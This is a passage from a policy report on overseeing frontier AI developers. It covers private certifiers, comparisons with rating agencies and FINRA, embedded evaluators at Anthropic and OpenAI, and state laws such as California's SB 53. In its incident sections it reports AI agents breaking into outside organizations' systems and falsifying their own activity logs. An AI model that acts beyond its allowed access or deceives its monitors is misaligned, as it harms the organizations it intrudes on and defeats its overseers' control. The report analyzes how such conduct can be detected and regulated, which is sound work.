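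The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central pay or repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety, because a second technician can put a probe in the same chimney. A second evaluator could rerun a certifier's tests on the same version of a model, which would expose invented or careless results but not whether both evaluators were running the wrong tests.

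California's SB 813 bans fees tied to an IVO's findings, but a developer could still drop an IVO that reported a violation, just as auditors in Gujarat who reported violations risked losing the next year's contract. The state agency that writes the criteria could probably require repeat testing of a sample of assessments as a condition of designation. Random assignment would be harder, because the audit is voluntary and a developer that disliked its assigned IVO could skip it. The law also sets aside no money for a central pool to pay IVOs.

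Random assignment would also end developers' freedom to switch overseers, which Ball values. A compromise would let a developer reject one or two assigned overseers but not choose its own.

### Rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies, which grade the risk that a borrower won't repay, are the closest historical parallel to Ball's plan. They were private firms with government recognition, and a high rating from them brought legal advantages. From 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used ratings from agencies it recognized to decide how much capital brokers had to hold against their bonds. Other rules limited some institutions to highly rated bonds. By 1975, the agencies had begun to charge the companies that issued the bonds instead of the investors who relied on the ratings.

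The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that grade in 2006. An issuer that disliked the grade one agency proposed could take the deal to another, and the commission described pressure on Moody's analysts to keep market share.

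The crash alone doesn't show whether the rating agencies were lenient or made honest mistakes, since almost everyone misjudged the housing market. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) offers better evidence about competition, from corporate bonds during the years when a third agency, Fitch, was taking business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. As Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies gave more generous ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults. Ball hopes for new competitors with fresh approaches in AI oversight, but when one arrived in this market, the quality of ratings fell.

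The penalties came late and were mostly financial. Standard & Poor's paid about $1.4 billion in 2015 to settle claims by the Justice Department and several states, and Moody's paid about $860 million in 2017. Both kept their federal recognition, and together with Fitch they still dominate the market.

### FINRA and its single license

Nearly every American firm that sells securities to the public must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), so stockbrokers can't choose among competing overseers. FINRA is a private nonprofit formed in 2007, when an older association of securities dealers merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It writes rules, inspects its members and can expel them. The SEC supervises it and must approve most of its rules. Google's proposal for an industry-based AI regulator follows the same pattern.

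This removes the race to the bottom, but FINRA has still missed major frauds. One was Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud, which he ran through certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. In 2009 a special committee of FINRA's board found that at least five sources had given FINRA credible information between 2003 and 2005 that the certificates might be fraudulent. FINRA was slow to respond partly because it was unsure whether the certificates counted as securities, and so whether it had authority over them. An AI overseer that covers only certain risks could be slow to act on others for the same reason.

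FINRA's record on individual brokers is mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used its public database to follow advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and those with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. Roughly half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA bars many brokers, but it evidently leaves a good number of repeat offenders at work. The study was possible only because FINRA makes disciplinary records public. No similar database exists for AI evaluators or the companies they check.

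The lack of competition may be worth accepting for frontier AI. Ball worries that a monopoly regulator will be needlessly burdensome, but the rating agencies became too lenient as they competed, and being too lenient is probably the worse error when the risk is a rare disaster.

### Who checks frontier developers in 2026?

AI evaluation does not yet work like either market. Most evaluators are small nonprofits, and much of what they get from developers is access to models and staff rather than fees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the field as obscure until that summer and still without a settled way to fund itself. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that it needed a viable business model.

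The sudden demand followed a series of incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, and one from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgment than human researchers.

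On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the pledge. At the end of the month both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to using outside auditors or evaluators.

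The table lists the arrangements the two companies had announced by late November.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can require redactions |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | It needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
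| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Tests of models and their safeguards | Anthropic pays, and Accenture has other business with it |
| Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | OpenAI preapproves the staff it can interview |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
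| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, which analyzes the inner workings of models | OpenAI | Models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

#### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic has come closer to its promise. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They did not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize publicly without revealing the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted considerable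 control over what outsiders could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

The first big test of these terms came on November 5 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much is missing, but they have to take the conclusions largely on trust. That may be unavoidable when evidence of danger is also a trade secret, and it makes the evaluator's independence more important.

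Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This is stricter in one respect than SB 813, which does not flatly ban financial dependence. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) notes that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

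#### OpenAI's evaluators

OpenAI named its four evaluators on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will work there for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reproduces some of the details. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

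*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week pilot by Transluce, starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like." A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get an unredacted report.

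This is also the critics' main complaint. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI voluntarily commissioned valuable work from credible partners, but that the program falls well short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI's announcement ties the program to the White House accord and, as he notes, doesn't mention the pledge.

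Employees may also hesitate to help. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

#### Access in place of fees

Nonprofits that take no money from developers face a weaker form of the pressure that corrupted Gujarat's auditors, because they still need developers to let them in again. Transluce expects to do a larger assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, but the details depend on OpenAI's agreement. Its promise to publish refused requests helps, since shutting it out would do some damage to OpenAI's reputation. Goodfire is in a more awkward position. Mowshowitz says its role looks much like contract work, and he cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire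 turned this down.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's disclosure of those ties counts in its favor, but the point about authority is hard to answer, because Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, while a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors.

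### Revoking a license that several developers share

Under Ball's rule, every client of a failed overseer loses its legal protection. Like the vigilant incentive, this takes away a benefit when an overseer misses something it should have caught. But the vigilant incentive can take back small payments often, while Ball's commission would mostly act after a serious failure, by revoking the whole license.

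Suppose, hypothetically, that a license is worth $50 million in future profit to a certifier, and that skimping on tests saves it $5 million a year. The threat of revocation deters skimping only if skimping raises the annual chance of losing the license by more than 10 percentage points. If the commission acts only after a disaster, and skimping adds 2 points to the annual chance of one, the certifier's expected loss is $1 million a year, less than the $5 million it saves. The periodic audits Ball proposes could make skimping more likely to be caught, especially if the commission repeated some of the certifier's tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

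The commission would find it hardest to revoke a certifier's license when several leading developers shared that certifier. METR, which already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, is a likely candidate for that position. If it held a license of the kind Ball proposes and then lost it, few other organizations could take over quickly, since OpenAI needed about two months after Altman's pledge just to agree on terms for limited pilots.

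The accounting industry has faced the same problem. In 2002 the Justice Department prosecuted Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, for destroying documents about its client Enron. The firm collapsed, and more than 2,000 public companies had to find new auditors, which they could do because four large firms remained. When prosecutors found in 2005 that one of those four, KPMG, had sold illegal tax shelters, they let it pay $456 million and avoid trial. Many observers thought a major reason was the fear of having only three large firms left. By then the Supreme Court had also overturned Andersen's conviction, three years after the firm collapsed.

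A government can credibly threaten to close an overseer when rivals have room for its clients. When they don't, smaller penalties would be easier to use. In 2015 the SEC barred Standard & Poor's for a year from rating one type of commercial mortgage security, and the firm lost business but stayed open. A commission for AI could stop a certifier from taking new clients for a year, or bar it from certifying cybersecurity safeguards until it had fixed its tests. Ball's proposal could also give innocent clients a fixed period, such as six months, to find another certifier before they lost their protection. The commission would then be more willing to revoke a license, though developers would have less reason to choose a certifier carefully.

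California avoids this dilemma under SB 813 because no developer's legal protection depends on an IVO. The state could suspend one without exposing its clients to lawsuits.

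## What does California's SB 53 require, and what has it changed?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report certain serious incidents to the state. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Unlike SB 813's program for auditors, it is mandatory for the companies it covers, but it doesn't require anyone outside those companies to check what they publish. When AI agents broke into other organizations' computer systems in 2026, California officials decided that OpenAI had no duty to report the best-known case.

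### Which companies have which duties

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The enacted text, reproduced in the AGORA database's *California SB 53* (2025), counts fine-tuning and other later training toward that total. A model that took 7 × 10^25 operations in its main run and 4 × 10^25 afterwards would therefore exceed the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^26. This addresses Dean Ball's complaint that thresholds miss models that gain much of their ability late in training, but not his complaint that the computing power of today's frontier will soon be ordinary. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

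Most of SB 53's duties apply to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Publish a report when it releases a new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
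| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and also about whether it follows its framework |
| Pay a civil penalty for violations | No | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers. A startup with $100 million in revenue that trained a frontier model with investors' money would have to report an incident, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so. The act also bars all frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers.

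These duties concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
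- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage under the act. The act also does not cover most of the harms in the debate about liability. For example, it would not cover a customer's use of a model to defraud 200 people, because the customer is supervising the crime himself and the losses would be far below $1 billion.

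### A standard that the developer writes

A frontier AI framework explains how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The act requires the framework to cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight.

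Developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks, in the words of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The act does not say what the answers should be, but developers must then do what they wrote.

Suppose developer P promises that outside experts will spend two weeks testing every new model for help with biological weapons, while developer Q promises to consider outside testing where appropriate. If P is in a hurry and releases one model after nine days of testing, it has broken the law and can be fined. Q can release every model with no outside testing and still comply, although that is much worse than P's nine days.

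SB 53 also lets a developer change the promises in its framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Having to announce such changes puts some pressure on a company, but less if its competitors are making them too.

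Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. The act doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company ran a model for 60 days without a promised safeguard, a court would have to decide whether that was one violation or 60.

### Public reports and confidential ones

A developer must publish a report on a new model by the day it deploys it, and can include the report in the system card, the safety document that many companies already issue. Deploying a model means making it available to others, unless the purpose is mainly development or evaluation. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing anything about it.

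Legislators covered that period with the confidential summaries of internal-use risk, which go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency. The public cannot obtain these summaries, or incident reports, through records requests. Legislators and the governor may receive incident reports, possibly with what companies call trade secrets redacted (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the office must also produce an annual incident summary that doesn't name companies.

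Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the emergency office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

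1. Somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It does not count if the deception happens in a test designed to produce it.

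Only the fourth kind can occur before anyone is hurt.

### What legislators cut

Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The CalCompute plan remains in the act but depends on funding. He added the transparency rules that summer, after Newsom's working group published its report. At a hearing on July 16, he said that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, is about transparency and not liability (CalMatters, transcript of the *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025).

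The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved that month still included the yearly audits of whether a developer followed its own safety protocol. The auditor would have sent the attorney general a short summary within 30 days. At the hearing, Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce said that nobody understood the technology better than developers and that audits would only create a "cottage industry". This objection is weak because checking whether a company followed its own protocol takes less expertise than building the model, just as accountants can audit a business that they know less about than its managers do.

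Legislators removed the audits in September, along with much else.

| | July 2025 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments for internal models | Public | Confidential summaries |
| Changes to the definition of a covered developer | The attorney general, by regulation | The legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
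| Critical safety incidents | Broader | Several kinds count only if they cause actual harm |

The committee's staff wrote that these changes answered the opponents' concerns, while Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weaker bill to lobbying by the technology industry. One opponent, the trade association TechNet, had warned that detailed accounts of a company's security would help attackers. That is a fair argument for keeping some of the material confidential, but not for withholding it from an auditor.

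The narrower definition of an incident mattered most. In July, Wiener told the committee that developers would have to report incidents such as loss of control over a model and major cyberattacks. Under the enacted text, developers have to report loss of control by itself only if someone dies or is injured.

Anthropic supported the bill, and the Assembly passed it 45–7 on September 12, according to the Senate's floor analysis. California Legislature (2025) lists Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sponsors.

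### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Most leading developers already published safety frameworks before SB 53, as the act's findings state. The main change in January 2026 was that it became illegal for a large developer to violate its own framework.

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards to stop models in this category from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI appeared to have released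 the model without these safeguards, and accused it of breaking the framework and therefore the law.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy. OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model.

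Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

OpenAI's honest belief in its own reading would not necessarily protect it, because the act excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith but not failures to follow a framework. The note in the safety report may not help much either, because a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change. OpenAI could answer that it didn't change the framework and only explained what it had always meant. A court would probably have to settle this by reading the framework much as it reads a contract.

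The factual dispute is harder for an outsider to settle, because the people with the best evidence all worked for OpenAI. OpenAI said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks independently. That is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show what the newer model could do.

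The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and there is no public sign that it has acted on the complaint. Other companies' lawyers may conclude that an ambiguous framework is safer than a clear one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the act requires so little that violating it would be "especially embarrassing", since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

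No one seems to have systematically and independently scored the frameworks against the act's ten topics. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) still treat the right level of detail in a framework as an open question in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment on putting SB 53 into practice. They think California's first choices will shape how it manages these risks for years. Since the report, one writer has moved to the state emergency office, another to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, to OpenAI.

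### The 2026 incidents as a test

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several similar cases came to light over the following two months.

| Incident | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May | Reuters reported it in early September |
| OpenAI agents entered Hugging Face's systems in July | Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI identified its own agents days later |
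| Anthropic's models entered three organizations' systems | Anthropic disclosed it in July |
| Meta's systems gained unauthorized access to outside systems | It was public by early September |
| OpenAI agents behaved unexpectedly on the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau | OpenAI disclosed it in late September, after reviewing its models' behavior |

At an Assembly committee hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The San Francisco news site Mission Local, which reported his remark, wrote that SB 53 didn't cover the German, Anthropic or Meta incidents either. A spokesperson for the office said SB 53 was not intended to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

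Snow's conclusion is clearly right for the first three kinds of incident, since nobody is known to have died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind is less clear. The act's exclusion for testing covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED reported that it covers OpenAI's test, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. METR, which investigated afterwards, found that the agents had falsified some of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at the company's monitoring.

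The remaining condition is that the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. One official could reasonably say that a contained break-in at one company did not show this, and another that it did, because an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the dangers the act names. In Mission Local's account, Snow didn't explain which part of the definition the attack failed to meet.

If the attack had been reportable, the 15-day deadline might have added little. Hugging Face had already gone public, and OpenAI identified its agents within days, while its report to the state would not have been due until early August. A spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. In the German case, a broader definition could have required a report in May or June, which would have warned the state before the Hugging Face attack if OpenAI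 knew about the hijacking by then. Instead, the public found out from a news agency about four months after the event.

With voluntary disclosures, outsiders also cannot tell how many failures go unreported. A reporting duty matters most for companies that would not otherwise disclose them. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had admitted to containment failures, and that silence from the others did not mean they had none.

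Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. His view is somewhat credible because the vetoed bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut a model down, but he also wrote the bill and was running for Congress at the time. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had opposed the bill, said they had no regrets, and Khanna argued that the federal government should regulate these risks instead.

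#### A subpoena and some proposed repairs

In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena about a wider set of cybersecurity incidents. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) refers to developers' moral and legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks, including during testing, but does not mention SB 53, so Bonta may be relying on other laws. He could still use SB 53 if OpenAI's records showed that the company had broken its own framework, since that would be a violation even if the attack was not a reportable incident.

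OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organizations and published its findings (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

OpenAI had already asked for a stricter law in August, when it proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* treats this as a reversal, but it confuses SB 53, which did not exist until 2025, with SB 1047, the bill OpenAI opposed in 2024. The proposal is narrower than it sounds, because monitoring for an incident is not the same as reporting it to the state, and an agent that took over a public website without exposing confidential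 data might not be covered.

Newsom went further on September 18. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, contrasts his order with the tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The preamble to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes SB 53 as a set of "baseline requirements" and cites agents that defeated companies' security protocols. The order gave a group of experts two months to advise on stronger laws. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, the proposals under consideration would:

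- count loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack as critical safety incidents;
- require companies to have their frameworks, model reports and risk assessments verified under standards that an independent verification organization (IVO) considers adequate;
- place an IVO inside each frontier company to carry out regular audits;
- advance a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would test on an ongoing basis.

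The first proposal makes a small change to a definition. The others depend on IVOs, and the rules for designating IVOs are not due until 2028. If legislators adopted the proposals, SB 813's voluntary program would become the basis for mandatory checks, still without protection from lawsuits. TheWrap also reports that Newsom signed AB 1405, the companion bill that sets up a state registry of AI auditors.

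### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Two states have followed. When Newsom signed SB 53, New York's legislature had already passed Assemblymember Alex Bores's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which was waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. New York governors can negotiate amendments to a bill before signing it, and MultiState (2025) predicted that Hochul would use this power to bring the two laws closer together.

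New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of the RAISE Act in December 2025. Her office said that the law requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, and that it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Mondaq's April 2026 article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* gives January 1, 2027 as the law's effective date.

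New York gives companies three days to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15, and its penalties rise for repeat violations. New York's dedicated office may matter more than either difference. In California, the emergency office receives the reports, the attorney general brings the lawsuits and the Department of Technology reviews the definitions, so no agency has frontier AI as its main job. A shorter deadline helps only if the law's definition of an incident covers what happened.

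Illinois's SB 315, by State Representative Daniel Didech, is the first state law to require outside safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Large frontier developers must be audited every year starting in 2028. California considered its own audit requirement, which would have started in 2030, but abandoned it.

The audits could also help people in states that don't require them. A developer has one set of safety practices for its models, so an audit for Illinois will examine much the same testing and security that protect Californians. How much other states learn will depend on what Illinois publishes. Illinois also faces the shortage of qualified auditors that California's business groups complained about, and it will need auditors in the same year that California is supposed to finish its criteria for recognizing them.

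The sponsors of the three laws evidently do not think the laws are enough. In September 2026, Wiener, Bores and Didech jointly asked frontier companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of AI development, with third parties to verify it. They said the technology would probably advance faster than governments could act.

### Disclosure without an outside check

Publishing the frameworks has at least made it easier for outsiders to check whether companies keep their promises. The Midas Project had no access to OpenAI's offices, but it could compare a published promise with a published safety report, and OpenAI had to explain its interpretation in public. Before 2026, the group could have embarrassed OpenAI with a similar complaint but could not have accused it of breaking a safety law. The attorney general can also compare the published framework with any records he obtains by subpoena.

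That comparison works only when a violation is visible from outside the company. A skipped security review or a falsified test result would not normally appear in a published report. Employees might reveal such violations, and the act protects some who do, but it does not provide for inspections. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

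The act relies more on trust than on verification, although Ziosi and colleagues describe it as a "trust but verify" law that empowers government to check what companies claim. The emergency office must review the incident reports that developers send in, but the act gives it no power to inspect a company, demand its records or test a model. The attorney general can investigate, but usually only after something has gone wrong. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

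Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) judged the act more harshly in January, before any of the year's incidents. It compared the act with a set of principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague agreement, because the act provides "disclosure of intentions" rather than verified compliance. It also noted that SB 1047 would have scored better on several principles.

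OpenAI controlled the terms of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face attack. It let investigators examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. At its request, they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A court would need those facts to decide whether OpenAI had followed its framework, so the voluntary inquiry left out the part most relevant to SB 53.

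An audit like the one legislators removed would have had to cover that ground. It would still have been limited, because an auditor who checks only whether a company keeps its promises would pass developer Q every year. Catching Q requires someone with the authority to say that its framework is too weak, such as an agency, a licensed private overseer or an IVO with more power than SB 813 gives it.

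Some supporters see the act's modesty as its main virtue. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that by requiring disclosure instead of imposing technical rules and approvals, California left room for experiment and can base later rules on demonstrated risks, not hypothetical ones. This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it depends on the state learning about risks when they are demonstrated. In 2026, the reporting rules did not cover the first known cases of AI agents breaking into outside organizations, and legislators learned about them from victims, journalists and the companies themselves. The emergency office's first annual summary of incidents, due in 2027, may not include any of these cases.

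## What would the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act do?

Employees are often the first to know that an AI developer has skipped a safety test or left a model easy to steal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced on May 15, 2025, would bar employers from punishing workers who report such problems to the government, to Congress or to their own managers. Unlike most whistleblower laws, it would protect some warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken. The bill was still pending in November 2026.

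### Dangers that break no law

Suppose a tester finds that a new model can hide its actions from the company's monitoring software, and the company releases it anyway. No federal statute forbids the release. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains why the tester might have no legal claim if the company fired her for objecting. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Federal laws for private companies mostly protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud against shareholders. Most state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, although New York's goes further.

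In 2024 this gap became a public issue at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving the company, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement that would have barred him from ever criticizing it, and so risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. The law gave him little help, but OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The letter asked AI companies to promise:

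- not to ban criticism about risks, or take away earned equity because of it;
- to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization;
- to let employees raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

According to Capitol Releases, Grassley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the same year about the company's restrictive agreements. His office's summary of a June 2025 interview, *ICYMI Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*, gives his main reason for the bill, which is that nondisclosure and severance terms deter workers from going to the federal government, including Congress. His aim is therefore narrower than that of the letter, which also sought a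 right to speak in public.

### Whom and what the bill would protect

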